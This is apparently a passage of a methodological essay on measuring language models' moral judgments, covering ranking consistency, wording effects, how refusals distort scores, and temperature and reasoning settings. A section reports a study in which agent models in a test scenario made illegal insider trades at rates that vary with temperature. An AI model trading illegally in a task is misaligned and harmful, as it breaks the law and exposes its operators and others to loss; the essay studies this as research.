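Grok, Gemini and Llama changed much more, and their rankings for the reversed prompts were often nearly the opposite of the originals. At the fourth level, for example, Grok ranked physical care as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. The same pattern would appear if the researchers had mistakenly failed to switch the meanings of "1" and "2" in their code for the reversed prompts. The probabilities are public, so others can check for this mistake, but until someone does, the results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are safer evidence about order effects.

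### What averaging can create

The researchers also averaged each model's 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averages fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, and also passed the mixture test. The researchers call this an "aggregation artifact" because the averages had an order that most of the separate sets lacked.

In the study's detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level in both presentation orders. This contradicts the statement in the abstract that the averaged order matched no individual set. The averaged rankings of DeepSeek and Grok each differ from one of their individual rankings only by a swap of two neighbouring items.

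Averaging can still mislead, because it can turn rankings into a cycle or cycles into a ranking. The study gives an example of the first with three options, x, y and z. In one set, a model prefers x to y with a probability of 0.9, y to z with 0.6, and x to z with 0.9, which fits the ranking x, y, z. In another set, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fit the ranking y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

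On the measurement-error view, averaging should reveal a preference order because the errors cancel. The researchers reply that averaging was unnecessary because they read the probabilities directly. But reading them directly removes only sampling noise. If a presentation order makes one answer more probable, the probability already includes that error. The averages also mixed acts of different severity, so they aren't a clean test of whether rewordings of the same dilemma share a preference.

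### More than one ranking at a time

A model's inconsistent choices could reflect chance errors around a single preference or the absence of any preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose a third possibility, that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y a third of the time each. It will choose x over y in two-thirds of runs, and likewise y over z and z over x. The combined choices form a cycle even though none of the rankings does.

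Researchers gave seven open-weight models every pair of 50 characters from the Moral Machine and asked which one to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The models' choices still didn't fit a single ranking with uniform noise when the researchers held the prompt and presentation order fixed, so differences in wording can't fully explain the inconsistency.

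Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that allowed for several rankings and estimated how many each language model effectively used. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. For the Moral Machine characters, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest estimates are less certain, because the method recovered up to four rankings well in simulations but did worse with five.

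A model's answers can fit several rankings without reflecting several sets of values. When the researchers asked which of two US cities had more people, OLMo 3 7B's answers fit 4.9 rankings and Qwen 2.5 14B's fit 3.0. City populations have only one correct order, so patchy knowledge can apparently look like a mixture of rankings too.

Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict new choices better than one does. This can be true even if no mixture of rankings fits exactly, so their finding need not conflict with the transitivity study, in which only 13 of 60 sets fitted a mixture. The two studies also tested different models and items.

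### What would separate the explanations

One test is to write two independent sets of wordings for the same dilemmas and see whether a model's average answers to each dilemma agree between the sets. If the model's preferences vary between dilemmas with variance V, and wording adds error with variance W, the expected correlation between averages over K wordings is V/(V + W/K). When V and W are equal, the correlation is 0.50 for one wording and 0.91 for ten. If the model has no preferences that persist across wordings, V is zero and adding wordings won't raise the correlation.

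However, agreement between two random samples from the same stock of wordings would be weak evidence of an underlying preference. Both averages estimate the average of that stock, so they would converge even if the constitutive view were correct. Agreement is more informative if the two sets differ in kind, for example if different people write them or if one asks for ratings and the other for advice. A preference would explain why such different questions lead to the same answer.

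*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to this. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations, on a main set of 18 dilemmas. Each model rated both courses of action in 24 forms, which used different scales and phrasings. The average difference between the two ratings gave a stance from −1 to 1. A single form preserved the order of the dilemmas well, with a reliability between 0.79 and 0.97. Huang also let the models decide in free text, which another model classified. The stances from the ratings and the free text had a median correlation of 0.87.

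Yes-or-no answers were much less reliable. If a model endorsed sacrificing one person in 20% of runs when "yes" meant endorsement and in 90% when "no" did, Huang would estimate its stance as 0.20 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.10 and its bias as 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. The largest bias in the study was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking. Asking that model only one version of the question would have revealed more about its bias toward "no" than about its moral stance.

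The agreement between ratings and free text favours the measurement-error view, at least for how a model ranks dilemmas. Some of that agreement would be expected anyway, because the models broadly agreed on which sacrifices were acceptable. But Gemini 3 Flash's unusual ranking stayed the same across forms, which is harder to explain without a stable preference of its own.

Huang changed only the question and kept the story the same, while Libert and colleagues rewrote the whole scenario. Both results could therefore be right, because a model may have a stable stance on one telling of a dilemma and a different stance on another. Three scenarios with five paraphrases each are too few to run the two-set test properly. In the worked example above, the mean of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.18, and reducing that to 0.05 would require about 68 paraphrases.

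Research on other kinds of choice suggests that preferences are stable within a context but not across contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.3 70B had to choose between countries, paraphrasing the request mattered far less than whether the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that predicts which tasks a model will choose, including on unseen topics. Manipulating the pattern changes those choices. It is the kind of hidden variable that should not exist if the constitutive view is right. But the pattern also tracked how the model's preferences changed when a prompt gave it an evil persona, so a real internal preference might still differ between two platforms with different system prompts.

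### Framing effects in people

People's moral judgments also depend on wording. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a study that revised a set of dilemmas for human participants, cites evidence that people lean towards doing nothing when a question uses the word "kill" and towards acting when it emphasises "save". The revised questions avoid both words. For example, a question about killing an injured passenger to keep a helicopter in the air refers to throwing the person out.

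People often judge the trolley or the footbridge case differently depending on which they decide first, according to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*. Reading the trolley dilemma in a foreign language had no clear effect in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, which pooled three studies and found a shift of 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.29).

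Models seem more sensitive than people to some changes. Huang cites research in which models' yes-or-no bias far exceeded human framing effects, and Oh and Demberg cite a study in which models, unlike people, changed their survey answers because of typos. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added emotional images and stories with no bearing on the moral question and found that these could shift models' judgments by over 30%, even in clear-cut cases.

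The size of these effects is hard to compare between people and models. Experiments on people often give each wording to a different group, so they measure only the shift in the average answer, which can be much smaller than the share of people who would change their answers. Testers can give a model both wordings in separate requests and count every changed answer. The shift in a human average is comparable to the shift in a model's average, not to the share of the model's answers that change.

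Framing effects don't show that people lack moral preferences. The transitivity study cites research in which people's moral choices fit a ranking. A model's sensitivity to wording is therefore weak evidence against an underlying preference. Cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, are stronger evidence if they persist when the wording stays the same, at least against a single ranking.

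## How refusals and their scoring change the result

A change of wording or platform can also affect whether a model gives a verdict. Some replies are flat refusals, and others discuss the dilemma without choosing an option. Researchers often discard these replies before calculating a score, so if the unanswered questions differ between two platforms, the scores are based on different sets of questions.

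Suppose a test has 50 dilemmas about killing and 50 about lying, and a model accepts killing in 20% of cases and lying in 60%. Its overall acceptance rate is 40%. On another platform, a filter blocks 40 of the killing dilemmas at random, and the tester excludes them from the score. The model accepts killing in about 2 of the 10 remaining cases and lying in 30 of 50, so its overall rate rises to about 32 out of 60, or 53%, even though its answers to the remaining dilemmas are the same.

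*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals skewed the results of a test for bias. It asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room, that involved Americans or North Koreans with mental health conditions. All the refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping the refusals left 17 of Llama's replies about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. Keeping them made the North Koreans look better treated, because the scoring tools that could tell replies apart mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased.

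Newer models also refuse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because of its many refusals, whereas Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. A safety filter produced the refusals without giving a reason, and they seemed to depend more on the wording than on the decision. System prompts can also affect refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often on Philosophy Bench when its system prompt contained any kind of moral priming, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. A model may therefore refuse at different rates in the app and through the API, even without extra moderation in the web interface.

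### A utilitarian turn?

A dispute about OpenAI's models shows how much results can depend on non-answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. They sent each model the same two questions 1,000 times through the API at default settings. The first was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and the second was whether to push the person in the footbridge dilemma. In both prompts, they told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die.

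| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

In both dilemmas, "yes" is the utilitarian answer because it minimises deaths. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's answers had become "decisively more utilitarian" as its abilities grew. They wondered whether models that are better at logic are more easily swayed by moral arithmetic than by respect for individual rights, which is harder to put into operation. They acknowledged testing only one wording of each question.

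The paper attributes the outright refusals to content restrictions and leaves them out of one of its charts. This raises o1-mini's yes rate in the footbridge case from 40.1% to 59.9%, because the yes answers are divided by the 66.9% of responses that weren't outright refusals instead of by all responses.

But o1-mini has the higher yes rate on both prompts however the missing answers are scored. Even if every non-answer from o1-mini counts as no and every one from GPT-4o counts as yes, o1-mini leads by 40.1% to 11.0% in the footbridge case and by 99.2% to 69.3% in the trolley case. Different prompts could still change the result.

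### The same dilemma in four wordings

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested this in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used the reasoning models o3-mini and o3, along with the original GPT-4o snapshot and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models.

Each model responded to each wording 100 times. One wording reversed the answer options to "No or Yes". Another described the whole scenario instead of naming it, but still asked "Should I pull the lever?" A third asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of yes answers in the trolley case, with non-answers in brackets.

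| Model | Original | Reversed options | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 (0) | 99 (0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 (0) | 88 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o3-mini | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |

With the original wording, GPT-4o looks far less utilitarian than the reasoning models, as it did in 2025. (Its yes rate had been 30% nine days earlier.) The difference disappears when the prompt describes the scenario or asks what is permissible. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made answers more decisive, and that the trolley results don't confirm a utilitarian turn.

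Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering but said yes in every run of the original prompt. However, when he asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", the model chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" over "No, pull the lever" 91% of the time, which weakens the counterexample. By Huang's formulas, its stance in favour of pulling is 1.00 + 0.09 − 1, or 0.09, and its bias towards yes is 1.00 − 0.09, or 0.91. Himmelreich acknowledges the problem in a footnote. By contrast, o3-mini reversed its answer completely when the question was negated, as a model with a consistent view should.

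### One set of replies, several scores

GPT-4o's 100 replies to the original trolley prompt comprised 14 yeses, 17 noes, 48 evasive replies and 21 refusals. Its score depends on what the tester does with the last two groups:

| Treatment of non-answers | Calculation | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total | 14/100 | 14% |
| Drop only the refusals | 14/79 | 18% |
| Drop all non-answers | 14/31 | 45% |
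| Count them all as yes | 83/100 | 83% |

If each non-answer stands for an unspoken yes or no, the true rate is between 14% and 83%. Dropping the non-answers gives 45%, but this estimate assumes the missing answers would have split the same way as the explicit ones.

The 99% that GPT-4o reached on the permissibility question is outside the range. If the new wording had only turned non-answers into answers, 17% of responses would still have been no, but only 1% were. A drop from 17 to 1 in samples of 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance, and in Himmelreich's earlier run of 1,000 requests, even more of the responses (20.7%) were no. So the wording must have changed some explicit answers as well as the refusals.

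Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Many of GPT-4o's replies began with an apology and then discussed the ethics of the case. Himmelreich coded his 1,000 trolley replies under two rules. Counting only terse refusals gave a refusal rate of 13.7%, and counting every reply that contained a refusal phrase gave 43.6%. The yes rate across all replies was 30.3% either way, but a researcher who dropped the refusals would get 35% under the first rule (30.3/86.3) and 54% under the second (30.3/56.4). The choice of rule would therefore change whether GPT-4o appears to endorse pulling the lever more often than not.

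The type of apostrophe in a reply can change how many refusals a text filter counts. In a second dataset, Kashif and colleagues found that Llama refused requests about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as requests about Americans. Their original filter would have put the ratio at 1.15, because it searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals with a curly one. Himmelreich had to correct for curly apostrophes in 134 of o3's replies. If an app and an API format punctuation differently, a simple text filter could produce a false difference in refusals between them.

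### Whether the refusals hid a yes

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low yes rate to safety refusals rather than to a deontological belief that some acts are wrong even if they save more lives. He thinks the advisory phrase "Should I" triggered the refusals. On this reading, they concealed GPT-4o's disposition to endorse pulling the lever.

The described version partly supports him. GPT-4o was given the same kind of request for advice and said yes every time, which is hard to reconcile with a firm objection to pulling the lever. But this result also shows that "Should I" doesn't trigger refusals by itself. It didn't in the footbridge case either, where GPT-4o refused only 2% of the original requests and answered no to 97%.

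Missing information may have contributed to GPT-4o's evasive replies. Some of them included a question about which version of the trolley problem the user meant, which a full description would make clear. The original prompt's request for a death count may also have contributed. The described and permissibility prompts both omit this request as printed in the supplement, although the supplement may have shortened them. If it didn't, these prompts differ from the original in more than the feature they were meant to test.

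The results for the prompt "Should you pull the lever?" are harder to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4o's refusals conceal a yes. If they did, removing the refusals should have revealed mostly yeses. Non-answers fell to 3%, but GPT-4o said no in 59% of runs and yes in only 38%. When the question was negated, 55% of replies favoured pulling the lever, 1% opposed it and 44% were evasive. GPT-4o's explicit answers thus changed direction with the wording, and there is no obvious reason to treat either wording as the one that reveals its real view.

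Another problem with the permissibility question is that it differs in meaning from "Should I?" An act is permissible if it isn't forbidden. Someone might think that a bystander may either pull the lever or leave it alone, and still advise a friend to leave it alone. A model could therefore consistently answer no to "Should I?" and yes to "Is it permissible?" *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for giving psychological tests to language models, includes the moral question and the decision as separate versions of the trolley problem.

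People also distinguish the two questions. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, asked 660 participants to judge dilemmas in which a smaller wrong prevents a larger one. Participants judged the utilitarian option more harshly when asked whether the agent should choose it than when asked whether it was impermissible, wrong or blameworthy. That matches the direction of GPT-4o's shift. However, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal describe the differences as subtle and cite a trolley study in which more people thought the agent should divert the trolley than thought it permissible. The human evidence is a good reason not to treat the terms as synonyms, but it doesn't predict a jump from 14% to 99%.

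A refusal may not express a moral view. In 28 of the footbridge replies that Pfeffer and colleagues collected, o1-mini apparently mistook the dilemma for a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in several open-weight models the internal signal for refusing is largely separate from the one for moral judgment. It adds that this separation alone doesn't prove that refusals ignore moral content.

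Himmelreich concedes that he can't tell from his data whether GPT-4o has an underlying disposition or constructs its answers in context. The data show that the model's low score on the original prompt was poor evidence that it objected to pulling the lever, but they don't establish that it was a utilitarian whose refusals had hidden its answers.

### What survives in the footbridge case

The footbridge results are more favourable to the original claim. Each cell gives the percentages of yes, no and non-answers, in that order.

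| Model | Original | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of runs and o3 in at least 43%, while the two models without reasoning never did. The reasoning models have the higher rates however non-answers are counted. With the original prompt, the yes rate could be from 2% to 88% for o3-mini and from 5% to 60% for o3, depending on how refusals are counted, so neither can be compared with GPT-4o-mini's 7%. The rates for the described version fall within these ranges, so refusals could have hidden the whole difference between the models.

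The models rank differently when asked whether pushing is permissible. GPT-4o-mini has the highest yes rate, at 92%, and o3 drops to 9%. If o3 used "permissible" in its usual sense, it should have called pushing permissible at least as often as it advised it. It called pushing permissible much less often, which suggests that describing the scenario had its own effect or that o3 doesn't apply the two terms consistently.

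Comparing different models also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways too. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off, or nearly off, in the same five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The majority verdict changed in only 1 to 9% of 100 scenarios, depending on the model. Most of the scenarios weren't trolley problems and the reasoning settings were light, but a general shift towards utilitarian verdicts as large as the one reported for o1-mini would probably still have shown up.

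### Four ways to treat non-answers

The simplest remedy is to report non-answers as a separate category, as Pfeffer and colleagues did in their table. Kashif and colleagues recommend a further category for replies that open with a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is an AI, and then answer. In their first dataset, 28 of 160 scored replies about Americans began this way, but only 8 of 137 about North Koreans did. Refusals showed the opposite pattern, so merging the two categories would partly cancel out both differences.

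Huang separated refusals from replies with "no clear commitment" when coding free-text decisions. He also left two dilemmas about veterinary care out of the main set because they triggered refusals from particular providers. Removing an item for every model, not just those that refused it, means all scores are based on the same questions, but the conclusions no longer cover the topics on which the platforms differ most.

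Sending a follow-up request recovers some missing answers, as Barabadi and colleagues did when ChatGPT or Claude declined to choose. But only the model that refuses receives the extra message, so the two models are no longer tested the same way, and pressing a model for an answer may change what it chooses. Repeating the original request may not produce an answer. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and the refusals recurred when the researchers asked again. Because there were so few refusals, excluding them kept both models' scores within their original confidence intervals, but the treatment of non-answers matters much more when 69% of the replies are missing.

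A tester can also try to prevent non-answers by forcing a choice. The trolley prompt did this, but more than a quarter of GPT-4o's replies in the 2025 study still contained no answer. When forcing works, it can make a model appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to reply "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values, and these neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total. A forced-choice test would have recorded all of them as preferences. The study excluded neutral replies from its rankings, so the rankings are based on a different share of the questions for each model.

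Calculating bounds on the yes rate requires the fewest assumptions about missing answers. If a share y of replies is yes and a share m is missing, the yes rate lies between y and y + m. If platform A's yes share exceeds platform B's yes and missing shares combined, A has the higher rate whatever the missing answers would have been. Suppose an app gives 50% yes and an API gives 30% yes with 15% missing. The API's rate can't exceed 45%, so the app's is higher. If 25% of the API's replies were missing, its rate could be as high as 55%, and the comparison would be undecided. The tester still has to allow for sampling error in both bounds.

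Such bounds can be wide when much of the data is missing, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes. They also apply only to the wording that produced the replies, which is why GPT-4o's range of 14 to 83% didn't contain its score on the permissibility question. Finally, they assume that every non-answer hides a yes or a no. When a model declines because it lacks information, or because a filter intervened, there may be no verdict to recover. The share of non-answers on each platform is then a result in itself.

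## Whether sampling and reasoning settings can be made equal

Even if a model gives a verdict every time, its score depends on how the platform turns the model's probabilities into text and on how long the model reasons before answering. A tester cannot always make these equal by choosing the same settings on every platform, because several current models no longer accept those settings, and the same number can have different effects on different models.

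### What temperature does to a close call

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of candidate i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all the candidates. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between logits. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the candidate with the highest logit.

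With only two candidates, the probability of the favoured one is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the logits. Suppose a model answers the trolley problem in one word, and its logit for "yes" is 0.4 higher than its logit for "no":

| Temperature | Yes rate | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

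If the default temperature is 1 on one platform and 0.5 on another, a model that scores 60% on the first will score 69% on the second and look more consistent there. Temperatures in published studies differ by similar amounts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4, and Libert and colleagues used 0.7 for their main experiment, so the same model would have scored 73% in the first study and 64% in the second.

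Adding more dilemmas doesn't remove the effect of temperature. Suppose a test has 100 dilemmas, and a model's logit for yes is 0.4 higher than its logit for no on 80 of them and 0.4 lower on the other 20. Its overall yes rate is 56% at a temperature of 1 and 80% at 0. A model that favors yes on half the dilemmas and no on the other half, by the same 0.4, has a yes rate of 50% at both temperatures. A tester therefore can't correct for temperature by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

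Top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, can have a similar effect. If "yes" has a probability of 0.92, a model without this limit answers "no" in 8% of runs. With a top-p of 0.9, "yes" reaches the threshold alone, so the model never answers "no". The same setting doesn't change a 60–40 split, because neither answer reaches 0.9 alone.

Temperature can't change which answer is more common when the answer is a single word, but it can when the model writes an explanation first. Suppose a model can begin its explanation in three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to "no", while the other two have 30% each and always lead to "yes". The model never answers "yes" at temperature 0, because it always begins the first way, but it answers "yes" in 60% of runs at temperature 1.

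### Seven models at eleven temperatures

Libert and colleagues measured the effect of temperature with the published scenario in which a trading agent can use inside information. They ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 runs per setting and no top-p limit. They describe these patterns for six of the models:

| Model | Share of runs with an illegal trade |
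|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59 to 76%, slightly lower at higher temperatures |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at 0, 53.3% at 0.6, then lower again |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | Close to 0% throughout |

DeepSeek rarely broke the law at temperature 0 but did so about half the time at 0.6, so two testers who each used only one of these settings would report very different results. Its rate peaked and then fell as the temperature rose, which the two-answer formula can't easily explain. Under that formula, a less common answer rises steadily toward 50%. The temperature therefore probably changed what the model wrote before it acted.

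In these figures, a mismatch in temperature would change some comparisons between models but not others. At temperature 0, DeepSeek made slightly more illegal trades than Qwen. But with DeepSeek at 0 and Qwen at 0.7, Qwen would appear almost six times as likely to trade illegally. Mistral's lowest rate is above DeepSeek's highest, so Mistral does worse at any pair of temperatures. However, the smallest gap between those two is only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

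The three flat results could mean that these models were so unlikely to make the trade that temperature hardly mattered. With a logit gap of 5, for instance, the favoured answer appears in 99.3% of runs even at a temperature of 1. Large gaps could also explain why Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature on questions with correct answers.

Another possible explanation for GPT-5 is that its temperature never changed. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, according to a table users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In another thread there, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users report that the smaller GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1. The chat version of GPT-5 did accept other values, but Libert and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

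### Why temperature 0 still gives different replies

Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300-run test six times at a fixed temperature. The rate of illegal trades varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between repeats, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. They present this as evidence against the common assumption that temperature 0 makes a test reproducible.

The variation is roughly what chance would produce. If the true rate is 50%, the result of a 300-run test has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 points. On average, the highest and lowest of six such results differ by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 7 points. At a true rate of 5%, the expected difference is about 3 points. The repeats are therefore not evidence that the models changed between tests.

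The rates at temperature 0 are better evidence. If a model gave the same reply every time, either all 300 runs would contain the illegal trade or none would. DeepSeek made the trade in 16 of 300 runs (5.3%), so its replies to the same request must have differed.

Rounding is a likely explanation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each step rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups these additions. The same dilemma can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the provider is.

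These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. They would hardly ever overturn a logit gap of 0.4, so a one-word verdict with that gap should be stable at temperature 0. A long explanation involves many more token choices, and once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, two runs of a 50-token explanation would differ about 5% of the time, and two runs of a 2,000-token explanation about 86% of the time. A model that reasons for longer therefore has more chances to reach a different verdict, though not every changed token would lead to one.

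According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an unofficial guide for developers, Anthropic states in its documentation that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. A tester who uses temperature 0 therefore still needs repeated runs to measure how much the outputs vary when nothing else changes.

### Turning reasoning on and off

In April 2026, Madur compared five models with reasoning on ("thinking" mode) and off or nearly off ("instant" mode). The 100 scenarios included 15 trolley-type problems, 25 cases based on moral foundations, 10 contemporary policy dilemmas, 10 pairs of paraphrases and 10 sets of three that differed only in a demographic detail. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, giving a yes-or-no judgment and naming the ethical theory it had applied, such as utilitarianism.

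| Model | Instant → thinking | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Theory changed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off → limit of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% | Default |
| GPT-5.5 | None → medium | 84 | 6% | 11% | Default |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal → low | 532 | 1% | 10% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Off → on | 912 | 8% | 19% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Off → on | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 0 |

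A verdict counts as changed when the majority of a model's three instant answers differs from the majority of its three thinking answers. Some of these changes may be noise, since even within one mode, a model's three answers disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model. Madur didn't compare two separate sets of instant answers, which would have shown how often the majority changes when the reasoning setting stays the same. Noise could easily explain the one changed verdict each for Claude and Gemini, but the 8 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen are more likely to include a real effect.

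Turning on reasoning didn't make the models agree more overall. Krippendorff's alpha, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. But Madur found more agreement on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode. The average number of pairs that agreed on these rose from 5.4 to 6.7, out of ten possible among the five models.

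That increase is weak evidence that reasoning brings models closer together. Madur notes that it wouldn't remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. The way the 21 scenarios were selected is also a problem, because some of the disagreements in instant mode were probably accidental and would tend to disappear on a second test even without reasoning. Accidental agreements would also tend to disappear, and the models were no longer unanimous on 4 of the other 79 scenarios when they reasoned.

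Reasoning also seemed to make verdicts less dependent on demographic details. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in 3 of the 10 sets in instant mode and 1 in thinking mode, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from 2 to 1. With so few sets, these changes could easily be due to chance. In a much larger sample, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning did little to keep verdicts from changing when the test protocol changed.

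The effect of reasoning is even harder to compare between models because Madur couldn't give them equal settings. Anthropic's extended thinking didn't allow a temperature of 0, so Claude ran at its default temperature, as did GPT-5.5. The other three ran at 0. Qwen also produced 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude. Claude's single changed verdict may mean that its judgments are stable or that 33 reasoning tokens are too few to change them.

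The instant and thinking settings also differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash still reasoned a little in "instant" mode because its lowest setting was "minimal". For GPT-5.5, Madur went straight from "none" to "medium", although the paper describes the thinking settings as the lightest that each provider offered. The results are therefore better evidence of how a particular change in settings affects a particular model than of which of the five models is most affected by reasoning.

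### What testers can still choose

Repeating Madur's experiment on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic would be difficult. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless reasoning is off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so testers can't choose a temperature for either. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to turn reasoning off.

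Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a similar restriction. Opus 5 allowed developers to disable thinking at most effort levels, but Opus 5.5 always thinks and returns an error if a request disables thinking or sets a token limit for it. Developers can choose only an effort level. As for sampling, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 20 August 2026 the company removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the main request methods in its Python library. (Top-k limits sampling to a fixed number of the most probable tokens.)

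| Model | Temperature | Can reasoning be off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not adjustable | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Adjustable only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not in Anthropic's current Python library | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash (April 2026) | Adjustable | No, "minimal" is the lowest |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3.5 397B (April 2026) | Adjustable | Yes |

OpenAI's API also no longer returns token probabilities for reasoning models. The study of whether models rank moral values used these probabilities to avoid sampling noise, and Kirgis used them to score several models. Neither method works on GPT-6 Astra, so a tester has to collect repeated answers instead.

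Platforms can handle an unsupported setting differently, even for the same model. According to the unofficial Opus 4.7 guide, a request sent directly to Anthropic with a non-default temperature returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the setting for the same model. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Sonnet 5. A researcher using OpenRouter could therefore set the temperature to 0, receive normal replies and report a setting that the model never used.

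Platforms can drop reasoning settings in the same way. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its general reasoning-effort setting for Claude models. It now passes the setting on for Claude 4.6 and later models. A test script run on one of these newer models in May and again in July could therefore have produced different amounts of reasoning.

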